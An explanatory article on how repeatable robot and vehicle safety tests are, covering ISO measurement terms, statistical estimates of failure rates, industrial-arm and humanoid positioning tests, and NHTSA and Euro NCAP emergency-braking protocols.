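# Repeatable measures of robot performance and statistical query methods for estimating failure risk

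## Why a safety test should give the same answer twice

In a robot safety test, engineers run a robot under a set of conditions and record how often it fails, for example by colliding, falling, stopping late or missing a position. They use the failure rate to decide whether the maker may sell the robot or whether people may work beside it. Manufacturers run these tests during development, independent laboratories run them for certification, and regulators rely on the results of both. For decades, most of the robots tested were industrial arms that went through fixed motions, and testing the same arm twice usually gave similar results. Walking robots, self-driving cars and machines with learned controllers vary more from one trial to the next, and testers can only sample the situations these machines will meet. As a result, two laboratories can follow the same procedure on the same robot and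 publish different failure rates without either making a mistake.

### Accuracy, repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology, the science of measurement, has settled terms for this problem. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of ISO 5725, defines accuracy as how close a test result is to the true value. Accuracy combines trueness, which is how close the average of many results is to the true value, and precision, which is how close the results are to one another, wherever the true value lies. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy has excellent precision and poor trueness.

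How much results vary depends on what stays fixed between measurements. Under repeatability conditions, one operator applies the same method to identical items in the same facility, with the same equipment and within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the method and items stay the same, but the facility, operator and equipment change. Two laboratories that test the same robot are therefore working under reproducibility conditions.

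Robotics researchers mostly use the word "repeatable". Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, call a test repeatable if any two runs of it on the same robot report the same number with probability at least 1 − β, where β is the probability of disagreement that the test's designers will accept. The definition is meant to cover runs by different organisations as well as reruns in one laboratory. Computer scientists call the same property replicability, and some early papers call it reproducibility, which can be confused with ISO's term.

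The definition that Capito and colleagues use is also stricter than anything in the standard, because it counts two results that are close but not identical as a disagreement. ISO observes that tests on presumably identical items in presumably identical circumstances do not generally yield identical results, and it provides ways to quantify the scatter. One is the repeatability limit, the difference within which two results should fall 95% of the time.

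Early studies of industrial arms called an arm repeatable if it returned to nearly the same point each time its controller sent it there. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from the repeatability of a test, which is its ability to produce nearly identical and accurate estimates for the same robot no matter who runs it. The distinction matters because an erratic robot can still have a stable failure rate. If a robot drops one box in a hundred at random, nobody can predict which box it will drop next, but a good enough test could measure the rate consistently. Two laboratories can also disagree about a very steady arm if one measures it cold and the other measures it after an hour's work. In practice, variation in the robot is hard to separate from variation in the test. When Weng and colleagues applied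 a positioning procedure written for arms to a humanoid, the results varied from trial to trial, which they attributed partly to the robot and partly to the procedure.

### Risk as an average over conditions

Capito and colleagues define risk as the probability that a specified undesirable event, such as a collision or a fall, occurs under a given distribution of test conditions. This distribution, which they call the nominal distribution and write as p, sets how often each starting position, disturbance or action by another road user comes up. For vehicles, researchers often fit it to large records of ordinary human driving.

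A failure rate means little without a stated p, the distribution of driving conditions it applies to. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. On its safety data page, Waymo claims about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo's claim and the department's finding can both be true because they concern different distributions of driving conditions.

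Once p is fixed, the failure rate is an average. Let x stand for one complete set of test conditions, and let ψ(x) equal 1 if the robot fails under them and 0 if it does not. The true value that the test tries to estimate is

r* = E[ψ(x)], with x drawn from p,

where E denotes the average over the distribution. Other measures of performance fit the same form as long as ψ stays within known bounds; ψ could be a tracking error in centimetres with a fixed maximum.

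Computer scientists call an estimate of such an average a statistical query. Michael Kearns introduced the idea in 1993 in machine learning theory, where a learning algorithm uses the average of a bounded function over the distribution of examples instead of the individual examples. The answer only has to be correct to within a stated tolerance, and anyone who can draw samples can supply one by averaging the function over them.

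Plain Monte Carlo sampling is the most direct way to estimate the failure rate r*. The tester draws n sets of conditions from p, runs the robot in each, and reports the fraction of runs in which it entered an unsafe state. The typical error is √(r*(1 − r*)/n), so halving it takes four times as many tests. (The pseudocode in Capito and colleagues also multiplies each failure by its probability under p, which cannot be right, because drawing the conditions from p already accounts for how common they are. In Weng and colleagues' formula, the weight correctly reduces to 1.) Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often and corrects for this by using a weighted version of the same average.

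### Two laboratories, one robot

Suppose that a robot fails in 1% of the conditions that p generates, and that two laboratories each run 1,000 tests on conditions they draw independently. Each laboratory should expect 10 failures, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. The chance that both record the same count is the sum of the squared binomial probabilities, about 9%. In roughly one pair in five, the counts differ by six or more, as when one laboratory finds 7 failures and reports 0.7% while the other finds 13 and reports 1.3%. ISO would express this scatter as the difference within which 95% of such pairs fall, which is about 9 failures, or 0.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the failure rate itself.

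A pass limit does not solve this problem. If the limit is a measured failure rate of 1%, each laboratory passes this robot when it counts 10 or fewer failures, which happens about 58% of the time. The two laboratories then reach the same verdict with probability 0.58² + 0.42², or about 51%, close to the 50% expected if each decided by a coin flip.

This is the worst case, since the true rate is exactly at the limit. With a true rate of 0.5%, the laboratories would agree about 97% of the time, and with 2%, about 98%. But makers who design to a limit have little reason to make robots much safer than it requires, so robots close to the limit may be common, and those are the robots that need a test.

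Scatter in test results is most obviously a problem for regulators, because makers can exploit it. A robot with a true failure rate of 1.5% should fail the test, and a single laboratory will pass it only about 12% of the time. But if the maker commissions five laboratories and submits the best report, the chance of a pass rises to nearly half. Scatter can also hurt honest makers. A robot that exactly meets the limit fails at any given laboratory 42% of the time, so bad luck alone may lead to a costly redesign. Buyers and researchers who rank robots can be misled too. If one robot fails 1% of the time and another 0.8%, and each is tested 1,000 times, the worse robot shows fewer failures in more than a quarter of comparisons.

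Capito and colleagues argue that bodies that write or enforce standards need tests to be repeatable for a testing programme to be valid, fair and feasible, and that the programme's designers should be able to prove repeatability before anyone runs a test. The second requirement seems right for both measurement and legal reasons. A manufacturer who disputes a failed test will want to know what the procedure guaranteed, and a few reruns that happened to agree are weak evidence of that.

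### What rare failures cost

All of this gets harder as failures become rarer. Take a robot that should fail no more than once in 10,000 tests. The cheapest possible demonstration is a run without any failure. A robot with failure rate r survives n tests with probability (1 − r)^n, so to support the claim that the rate is below r at 95% confidence, the tester needs n large enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

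n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

For r = 1/10,000 this gives about 30,000 tests. A handy approximation is 3/r.

Estimating the failure rate takes far more tests than bounding it. The estimate's precision depends on the number of failures observed. With k failures, half the width of a 95% confidence interval is about 1.96/√k times the estimate. Getting that down to 20% of the estimate takes 96 failures, or about 960,000 tests at one failure per 10,000. A single test rig running day and night at five minutes per test would need some 100 days for the failure-free demonstration and about nine years for the estimate.

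A test that allows no failures can give different verdicts on the same robot, even one much safer than required. A robot that fails once in 100,000 tests has a tenth of the permitted failure rate, but it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. Two laboratories that each ran 30,000 tests and allowed no failures would reach the same verdict on this robot only about 62% of the time.

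A short record without injuries is weak evidence of safety. Singapore's transport authority announced that 30 self-driving vehicles had covered about 189,300 km in the first nine months of 2026 without an accident that caused injury or death, according to The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S’pore roads* (2026). By the formula above, that distance rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one such accident per 63,000 km. The US rate of reported injuries in 2013 was far lower, at 77 per 100 million miles, or one per 2.1 million km. The vehicles may well be much safer than the bound, but their record is too short to show it.

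### The RAND calculation and the miles driven since

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They calculated how far driverless vehicles would have to travel to demonstrate their safety statistically, using the 2013 rates for all US motor vehicles as benchmarks. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

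| What the miles should demonstrate | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, given no failures, at 95% confidence | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers, at 95% confidence and 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

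Power is the probability that a study detects a real difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety in terms of deaths and injuries by test driving alone before releasing their vehicles, and they called for other methods, including simulation.

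Ten years later, one company has nearly reached the smallest figure for deaths, 275 million miles. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the total at 271.3 million, with about 50 million more each quarter. These miles were not failure-free, however. A motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo car and falling into the path of another vehicle, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). This death counts regardless of fault because the benchmark includes all deaths. Even if it were the only one, the distance needed for the same claim would rise from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take more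 than forty more years at the present pace. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one.

Waymo has now had enough injury crashes to estimate their rate fairly precisely. At the rate El Español gives, 0.67 per million miles, it has had about 182 over 271 million miles, which gives a confidence interval of about ±15%. Serious crashes are still too rare for a precise estimate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. This implies about 58 expected crashes and about 3 actual ones. Three is clearly fewer than 58, but the 95% interval for a count of three runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.8, so the top of the range for the rate is about fourteen times the bottom.

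Waymo chose the benchmark for its comparison with human drivers, but there is an outside check. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of US motor insurers, examined about 50 million autonomous miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. For injury crashes, Clubic gives the institute's figure as an 81% reduction, very close to Waymo's 82%. This agreement is reassuring about the analysis but is weaker evidence of repeatability, because the two analyses presumably share many crashes, whereas two laboratories would each draw their own sample.

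Kalra and Paddock's point about testing before release still holds. Waymo collected most of its miles by carrying passengers, after regulators had allowed its cars on the road. The maker of a new or substantially changed robot has to produce its evidence from a limited number of tests.

### Why a confidence interval does not make two runs agree

Agreement between studies rises only slowly as they cover more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a study of about 5 billion miles would have 50% power to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers when its death rate is 20% lower. Two independent studies of the same fleet would therefore give the same result half the time. Extending each to 11 billion miles raises the power to 80% and the chance of agreement to 68%.

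Two laboratories can follow the same method correctly and still report different failure rates, because a confidence interval does not guarantee that repeated tests will agree. As Kalra and Paddock explain in a footnote, if someone repeated the experiment and the analysis many times, 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. The laboratory that found 7 failures in 1,000 tests would compute an interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.4%, and the one that found 13 would compute 0.7% to 2.2%. Both intervals contain the true rate of 1%, even though the second laboratory reports nearly twice the failure rate of the first.

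Suppose each estimate lies within a sampling error γ of r*, except with probability c. Two estimates then lie within 2γ of each other, except with probability at most 2c, and this assumption alone guarantees nothing stronger. When two samples are equally large, the second result falls inside the first one's 95% interval about 83% of the time, not 95% as people often assume, because both results have sampling error.

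Running more tests shrinks γ but does not make the laboratories' numbers match. If each laboratory in the example ran 100,000 tests instead of 1,000, the typical error would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 percentage points. The chance of identical counts would also fall, from 9% to 0.9%, because the results would spread over more possible counts. For a robot exactly on the pass limit, the laboratories would still reach the same verdict only about half the time.

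Accelerated tests that stop once the relative half-width drops below a set threshold have the same problem. Capito and colleagues point out that this rule gives an estimate statistically close to r* but does not guarantee that a second run will give the same one. When they ran one published crash-risk test 100 times on the same simulated vehicle, with the same threshold, they got 100 different estimates. To report matching numbers, testers have to give up some resolution, for instance by rounding every estimate to the middle of a cell of fixed width. Even then, a cell boundary close to the true value can lead two laboratories to report different results, just as the 1% limit did.

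## Positioning tests on an industrial arm and a humanoid

An industrial arm is about the easiest robot to test twice with the same result. Its base does not move, its controller can repeat one movement thousands of times, and the tester only has to measure where its hand stops. The standard for this test is ISO 9283, *Robots manipulateurs industriels* (1998), titled *Manipulating industrial robots* in English. Its best-known measure is pose repeatability, where a pose is a position and an orientation. This is repeatability in the older sense, meaning how closely the arm's stops cluster when it returns to one commanded pose from the same direction. Makers quote values between 0.010 and 0.100 mm and, according to *Measuring position repeatability of industrial robots*, a post by the Montreal robotics laboratory CoRo, give no other measure of positioning in their brochures.

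### The ISO 9283 procedure

Much of the procedure keeps conditions constant. The tester holds the room at 20 ± 2 °C and preferably leaves the arm and the instruments in it overnight so that their temperature settles. If the maker specifies a warm-up, the arm completes it before the test. During the test, the arm carries its full rated load and moves at maximum speed.

The tester places the largest possible imaginary cube in the part of the workspace that the arm will use most, and picks a plane that cuts diagonally through it. Five reference points lie on this plane. One is at the centre of the cube, and the other four are on the plane's diagonals, each a tenth of the diagonal's length from a corner.

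In each cycle the arm visits all five points in a fixed order. At each point it stops, and the tester waits for it to settle before recording its position. ISO calls this wait the measuring dwell and sets no fixed length for it, but recommends measuring the arm's settling time beforehand in order to choose one. After 30 cycles the tester has 30 readings at each point. (Weng and colleagues give the recommended number as 20 to 50, but the standard's own figure is 30.)

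The arm must approach each point from the same direction every time. Gears have a little clearance, so the side of the gap a joint rests against depends on which way it was turning when it arrived. Mixing directions adds this difference to the scatter. The result may be several times larger, according to *Measurement of industrial robot pose repeatability*. A separate ISO test measures the effect by having the arm approach each point along three perpendicular paths.

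### From the readings to one number

For the n readings at one reference point, the tester averages the coordinates to find the centre of the cluster, which ISO calls the barycentre. The distance of reading j from the centre is

l_j = √((x_j − x̄)² + (y_j − ȳ)² + (z_j − z̄)²)

With l̄ as the mean of these distances and S as their standard deviation, √(Σ(l_j − l̄)²/(n − 1)), the pose repeatability is

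RP = l̄ + 3S

RP is the radius of a sphere around the centre. Orientation is measured separately, as three standard deviations either side of the mean for each angle.

Here are five made-up readings, in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) from the commanded position:

| Visit | x | y | z | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | −10 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | −4 | 9 |
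| 4 | 14 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 12 | −4 | 3 | 5.6 |

The centre lies √(12² + 4² + 3²) = 13 µm from the commanded position. This offset is the arm's positioning accuracy and is not part of RP. The measured positions' distances from the centre have a mean of 5.6 µm and a standard deviation of 2.97 µm, so RP is 5.6 + 3 × 2.97, or about 14.5 µm. An engineer could remove the 13 µm offset by commanding a slightly different point, but this would not remove the scatter.

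RP varies from test to test, even on an ideal arm, whose stops scatter independently, equally in all directions and according to a normal distribution. For such an arm, a 30-cycle test has a typical error of about 9% of RP, and two laboratories' results differ by no more than 25% in 95% of pairs. If the arm's RP is 0.020 mm, a 25% difference is 0.005 mm. Two laboratories that round to the nearest hundredth of a millimetre will almost always both report 0.02 mm. For an arm with an RP of 0.025 mm, which is on a rounding boundary, they would agree only about half the time.

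### Three runs on each robot

Weng and colleagues adapted this procedure and ran it three times each on a UR10e, an industrial arm made by Universal Robots, and a G1, a humanoid made by Unitree Robotics. The arm's average displacement was 0.017 mm in every run, with negligible variation. The humanoid's average clearly differed between runs, and the spread within each run also differed.

The G1 stood on its own legs during the test. An impedance controller, which makes the joints give way under load like springs, kept its lower body steady, while a separate program calculated the joint angles, including waist rotation, needed to position the hand. Weng and colleagues used one reference point, near the torso, instead of five. In each cycle the robot moved its hand to a randomly chosen target to the right of that point, held still for at least three seconds, then returned to the reference point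 and held still for three seconds again. Because the first results varied widely, they collected 250 samples per run.

The random targets depart further from ISO 9283 than the number of samples does. An arm on the ISO cycle always reaches a given point from the same previous point, so it repeats one movement. The G1 always came back from the right, but from a different place each time, which could add to its scatter. Weng and colleagues' analysis suggests the effect was small, since the error hardly depended on where the movement began.

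The reported figure also differs from RP because it is an average displacement, without the three standard deviations that ISO adds. If 0.017 mm is the mean distance from the centre of an ideal cluster, RP would be about 0.039 mm, well within the range that makers quote for their arms.

Weng and colleagues describe the arm's result as consistent up to the fifth decimal place, which is hard to explain if its stops scattered randomly. If they mean the averages in millimetres, the three runs agreed to about 10 nanometres. In an ideal cluster with a mean distance of 0.017 mm, single distances have a standard deviation of about 0.007 mm, so averages of 250 readings would have a typical error of 0.0005 mm and would differ in the fourth decimal place. Perhaps the arm's stops hardly scattered at all, and the 0.017 mm is mostly a constant offset from the target. Or the readings may have come from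 the arm's own joint sensors, which would miss any bending of its links. ISO allows a measurement uncertainty of up to 25% of the quantity measured, here about 0.004 mm, so the fifth decimal place is far finer than the standard requires. The arm was surely much steadier than the humanoid, but this result does not show exactly how steady.

### Objections to the classical index

Weng and colleagues draw on two criticisms from Jean-François Brethé, who has studied the precision of industrial arms. In *Intrinsic repeatability* (2010), Brethé argues that the usual tests treat each stop as an independent draw from a distribution that never changes, whereas real robots drift as they repeat a movement. An arm with no random scatter, whose stopping position drifts steadily along a line by a total of 20 µm as it warms up over 30 cycles, would have an RP of about 14 µm, nearly the same as for the made-up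 readings above. A laboratory that started testing the same arm once it was warm would report a value close to zero.

Dependence between stops also reduces the information in a long test. If each stop has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further stop, then 250 stops estimate the average about as precisely as 13 independent ones. The standard deviation of the averages from separate runs would be more than four times what a tester who assumed independence would expect.

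The other criticism, which Weng and colleagues take from a 2007 paper by Brethé and Dimitri Lefebvre, is that a single radius describes a cluster well only if the scatter is equal in all directions. For example, one arm might scatter along a single line, with a standard deviation of 10 µm, and another equally in all directions, with a standard deviation of 7.2 µm along each axis. Both would have an RP of about 26 µm. But if the job is to push a pin into a hole that runs along the first arm's line of scatter, the first arm would hit the centre of the hole every time, while the second would typically miss it by 9 µm.

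Weng and colleagues describe the radius as typically related to a sphere that holds 95% of the measured points. The sphere from the ISO formula holds more, about 99.5% of stops for an ideal arm and about 99% for the arm that scatters along a line. ISO notes that testers can calculate RP even when the distances do not follow a normal distribution, but the share of stops inside the sphere then depends on the distribution. For any distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at least 90% of values lie below the mean plus three standard deviations.

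### Why the index still works for arms

The ISO standard covers only industrial arms, and several of its rules already address these objections. The warm-up removes much of the drift, and testers must collect the data for each characteristic in the shortest possible time. In a separate test for drift, they start the arm cold and cycle it continuously for eight hours. Where direction matters, they may report the scatter along each axis as well as the single radius, but these three axis figures still cannot describe a cluster that stretches diagonally between the axes.

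Measurements on real arms mostly support this defence. Khirani, in *Contribution of The Repeatability in Industrial Robots*, tested two arms and found that they were least repeatable when cold. Load strongly affected their scatter at first, but the effect faded as the arms approached a stable temperature. Brethé's objection therefore applies much more to a cold arm than to one warmed up as the standard requires.

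An outside check has also supported makers' figures. Robohub's *measuring position repeatability of industrial robots* describes tests in which engineers sent arms from two makers 30 times to each of three small spheres, in clockwise and anticlockwise order, with the hand in five orientations. One arm, the LR Mate 200iC, had a mean repeatability of 0.020 mm, the figure its maker specified. The engineers did not place their points on the ISO cube, and averaging over many positions hides differences between them. Still, the match suggests that for a warm arm on a fixed base, the single radius means roughly what buyers take it to mean.

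A standing humanoid falls outside that scope. ISO has a separate series of performance standards for service robots, and Genorma's *Robotics*, a catalogue of standards, lists a published part on manipulation. The G1's poor results therefore suggest that testers cannot apply the procedure to a new kind of robot and expect the same consistency. They are only weak evidence against ISO 9283 as a test of arms.

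### How much was the robot and how much was the test

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may share the blame with the procedure, and they say the findings may point to significant limitations in humanoids that use their whole bodies to manipulate objects. They believe theirs is the first study of positioning repeatability in such a robot. If so, no earlier result shows how consistent a well-built humanoid should be.

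There are good physical reasons to suspect the robot. An industrial arm's base is fixed, but the G1's hand moves whenever its body sways. If the body tilts at the ankles by 0.01 degrees, a hand one metre above the floor moves by about 0.17 mm, ten times the UR10e's average displacement. The robot may also have changed during the test. Each cycle includes two three-second pauses, so over 250 cycles the pauses alone take 25 minutes, during which motors heat up and feet may shift. Collecting more samples reduces random error but also allows more time for drift.

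Comparing the gap between runs with the scatter within them would help separate the two explanations. If the robot stays the same and its stops are independent, the averages of two runs of 250 samples should differ by less than about 0.18 standard deviations of a single stop in 95% of pairs. Gaps of that size would be ordinary sampling error, and the problem would be that the test reports more digits than its sample supports. Much larger gaps would mean the robot or its surroundings had changed between runs, or that successive stops were strongly correlated. A tester could also clamp the humanoid's pelvis to a frame and repeat the runs. If the averages then agreed, the legs would be the likely cause.

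Some of the disagreement seems to come from how the test reports its result. In a later series of 200 runs on the G1, with about 600 samples each, all but four averages fell within the same interval, about 0.19 mm wide. That interval is eleven times as wide as the UR10e's average displacement, so the humanoid is far less precise than the arm. But its average was stable enough that nearly all the runs produced the same result when rounded to steps of 0.19 mm. The three original runs had fewer samples and their averages were not rounded, so they would have disagreed in the later digits even if the robot had not changed.

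## Track tests of automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver has not. To test it, a laboratory drives the car towards a dummy target on a closed track and records whether the car brakes in time. This pass or fail result gives much less information than a positioning test, which measures a radius in hundredths of a millimetre, so two laboratories can more easily get the same result.

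In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs track tests of automatic emergency braking for its consumer rating programme, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* (2015), the decision that added emergency braking to the programme, the agency recommends a technology to buyers only if repeatable performance tests for it exist. The programme tests the brakes in a few tightly controlled situations and sets how many runs must succeed, but it does not estimate how often the brakes fail in normal traffic.

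### Controlling the run

NHTSA tests two systems by driving a car toward a lead car that is stopped, moving more slowly or braking. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes when the driver does nothing, and dynamic brake support adds force when the driver brakes too gently.

New brakes change as they wear in, so the laboratory first makes 200 stops from 80 km/h, much as an industrial arm is warmed up before its tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety objected that brakes on seven models had settled after 60 stops or fewer. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, required only 13 stops. NHTSA kept all 200 because it considered them critical to consistent braking from run to run.

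In tests of dynamic brake support, a robot presses the pedal at 254 ± 25.4 mm per second. The notice also lists this tolerance in inches, but as 0.1 inches per second instead of 1. The robot's braking alone must slow the car at 0.4 ± 0.025 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

In an earlier draft, testers found the pedal force needed for 0.3 g of deceleration by pressing the pedal slowly. This gave very repeatable settings, but when the pedal moved ten times faster in the tests, the cars typically braked harder than 0.3 g. In ISO's terms, the calibration had good precision but poor trueness. NHTSA replaced it with a series of trial presses that get progressively closer to the intended deceleration.

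The target also has to look the same to every car's sensors. NHTSA built a carbon-fibre copy of the back of a car, with real tail lights, and ran it along a 1,500-foot monorail to keep it in line. The rail made the runs more repeatable, but it was too short for the target to reach 45 mph, settle at a steady distance from the test car and brake safely. NHTSA therefore ran the braking scenario at 35 mph.

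### Five successes in seven

NHTSA had planned to require seven successes in eight runs of each scenario. Carmakers asked for five in seven, the rule in NHTSA's existing test of forward collision warnings, and NHTSA agreed. It argued that the rule had distinguished working systems from non-working ones and allowed some flexibility for new technology.

Ford supported the change with a coin-toss experiment, saying that five of seven covered 93.8% of all possible outcomes, which compared well with 99.6% for seven of eight. Those percentages match the chances of getting at most five heads in seven tosses and at most seven in eight, so they include scores that would just pass. The chance of passing is a more useful comparison. A car that brakes successfully in half its runs would pass 23% of the time under five of seven and 3.5% under seven of eight, so the change made the test considerably more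 lenient.

If a car succeeds in each run with probability s, independently of the other runs, its chance of passing a scenario is

P = 21s⁵(1 − s)² + 7s⁶(1 − s) + s⁷

The terms are the probabilities of exactly five, six and seven successes. If a car passes with probability P, two laboratories reach the same verdict with probability P² + (1 − P)². A car that succeeds in 90% of runs passes 97% of the time, and the laboratories agree in about 95% of cases. A car that succeeds in 70% of runs passes 65% of the time, and the laboratories agree in about 54% of cases. Agreement is lowest, at 50%, for a car that succeeds in about 64% of runs.

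Two laboratories agree less often when a car has to pass several scenarios. The warning test has three, and a car that succeeds in 90% of runs in each would pass all three 92% of the time. Two laboratories testing that car would agree on the result about 86% of the time.

### One run and no contact

NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) dropped the rule that a car must pass five of seven runs in braking tests. The laboratory now makes one run in each condition, starting at the lowest speed in each scenario, and any contact with the target fails the car. There are 19 conditions for crash imminent braking and 17 for dynamic brake support. One condition in each set checks that the car does not brake hard for a steel plate on the road. A car must pass all 36 conditions to get credit for emergency braking.

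NHTSA also raised the standard for success. In the 2015 plan, a car approaching a stopped target at 25 mph could hit it at up to 15 mph and still succeed, according to a safety group's comment on the plan. The new stopped-target tests allow no contact and run at up to 80 km/h (50 mph) for crash imminent braking and 100 km/h (62 mph) for dynamic brake support.

The table compares the rules, assuming independent runs with the same chance of success in every condition. Each cell gives the chance that the car passes, then the chance that two laboratories agree.

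| Success in each run | Five of seven, one scenario | Seven of eight, one scenario | All of 36 single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23%, 65% | 4%, 93% | 0%, 100% |
| 70% | 65%, 54% | 26%, 62% | 0%, 100% |
| 90% | 97%, 95% | 81%, 70% | 2%, 96% |
| 99% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 99% | 70%, 58% |
| 99.9% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 96%, 93% |

Laboratories can still disagree under the new rule, but they now disagree most about better cars than before. Disagreement is most likely for a car that succeeds in about 98% of runs, which has a roughly even chance of passing. Real cars probably succeed almost every time at low speed and less reliably near their limits, so a few hard conditions would decide most verdicts. If a car were certain to pass 35 conditions and had a 90% chance of passing the last, two laboratories would agree 82% of the time.

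NHTSA later postponed the new tests from model year 2026 to 2027, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. The industry had said very few vehicles would qualify for the top ratings on the original schedule. At least one car, the 2026 Tesla Model Y, has met the new criteria. NHTSA announced in May 2026 that it had passed eight categories of driver-assistance test, including both kinds of braking, according to The Brake Report's *Tesla Model Y Clears NHTSA's New Brake-Centric ADAS Tests* (2026).

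### The federal braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) will make automatic emergency braking a condition of sale, whereas a car that fails a rating test loses a recommendation but can still be sold. The standard requires cars to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that the car must not touch the lead vehicle in any of the standard's performance tests. Taken literally, this means that a single contact fails the car, no matter how many test runs the agency conducts.

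Makers certify their own cars, so they need to be confident that a car will pass before NHTSA tests it. Suppose the agency checked a car with 36 independent runs, as in the rating programme. To have a 95% chance of passing them all, the car could fail no more than about once in 700 runs on average. To demonstrate that reliability with 95% confidence, the maker would need about 2,100 runs without a failure. Engineers can avoid much of this testing by building in a margin, such as designing the car to stop a metre short of the target, but earlier braking may also cause more false alarms on the road.

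The compliance date is still 1 September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers, as set in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, whose systems struggled at high speed and in low light. The extension remains a proposal, although some trade reports treat it as settled. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, the proposal would also clarify the allowable tolerances on test speed. These tolerances matter for repeatability when a car is near its limit, because stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so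 a run that is 1% too fast needs about 2% more road.

Carmakers are also challenging the standard in court. Their trade group calls it practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

### How much real runs vary

The arithmetic above assumes that runs are independent, but NHTSA's laboratories have tested cars whose runs were not. Some systems improved with use. Others shut down after detecting no other cars for a while, or did not reactivate until someone restarted the ignition. Suppose a car brakes perfectly but its system shuts down after three runs. A laboratory that did not restart the ignition between runs would record three successes in seven, while one that restarted it before each run would record seven. More runs would not remove this difference, so the test procedure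 would have to specify when to restart the car.

Other failures are consistent. When NHTSA tested for false braking in eight track situations, only one vehicle braked unnecessarily, and it did so in every trial with the steel plate but in no other situation. Two laboratories testing that car would easily agree. If most cars behave this consistently, repeating runs in one condition adds little information, and NHTSA's change to single runs at many speeds is a better use of track time.

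In its 2014 track evaluations, NHTSA tested an Acura MDX, a BMW i3, a Hyundai Genesis and a Jeep Grand Cherokee against draft procedures. None reached the reference values for crash imminent braking in at least seven of eight runs in every condition, and only the Jeep did so for dynamic brake support. To assess repeatability, NHTSA tested the Jeep once a month for four months. This design can reveal large changes over time, but it provides little evidence about other models. Eight runs per condition each month would give 32 runs per condition. Even if all 32 succeeded, they would rule out only failure rates above about 9%, at 95% confidence.

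Test results vary between programmes as well as between runs. Neurauter and colleagues compared driver-assistance protocols from several organisations and found differences in scenarios, numbers of trials and equipment, all of which directly affect a vehicle's assessment. A car can therefore do well in one programme and badly in another even without random variation.

### Points instead of a pass

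Version 4.3 of Euro NCAP's car-to-car protocol had 134 scenarios. The newer protocol, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025), also covers motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists, and combines performance predictions with verification tests on the track. Euro NCAP gives credit for each test a car passes, so a car that fails one run loses points but doesn't fail the whole assessment.

Adding up points across scenarios makes results more stable but makes two laboratories less likely to agree exactly. If each of 134 scenarios were worth one point and a car had a 90% chance of success in each, its score would average about 121, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Two laboratories testing the car would report the same total only about 8% of the time. Converting points to stars hides most of these differences, except when a car's score is near the boundary between two ratings.

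### The case for a pass-count test

Weng and colleagues point out that standards bodies and regulators face extreme limits on testing effort and cost. Track tests fit within those limits. The old warning test took at most 21 runs and the new braking assessment takes at most 36, while demonstrating that failures are rare takes tens of thousands. The rules are public, as were the drawings of NHTSA's original target, so a manufacturer can run the test in advance and check a disputed result.

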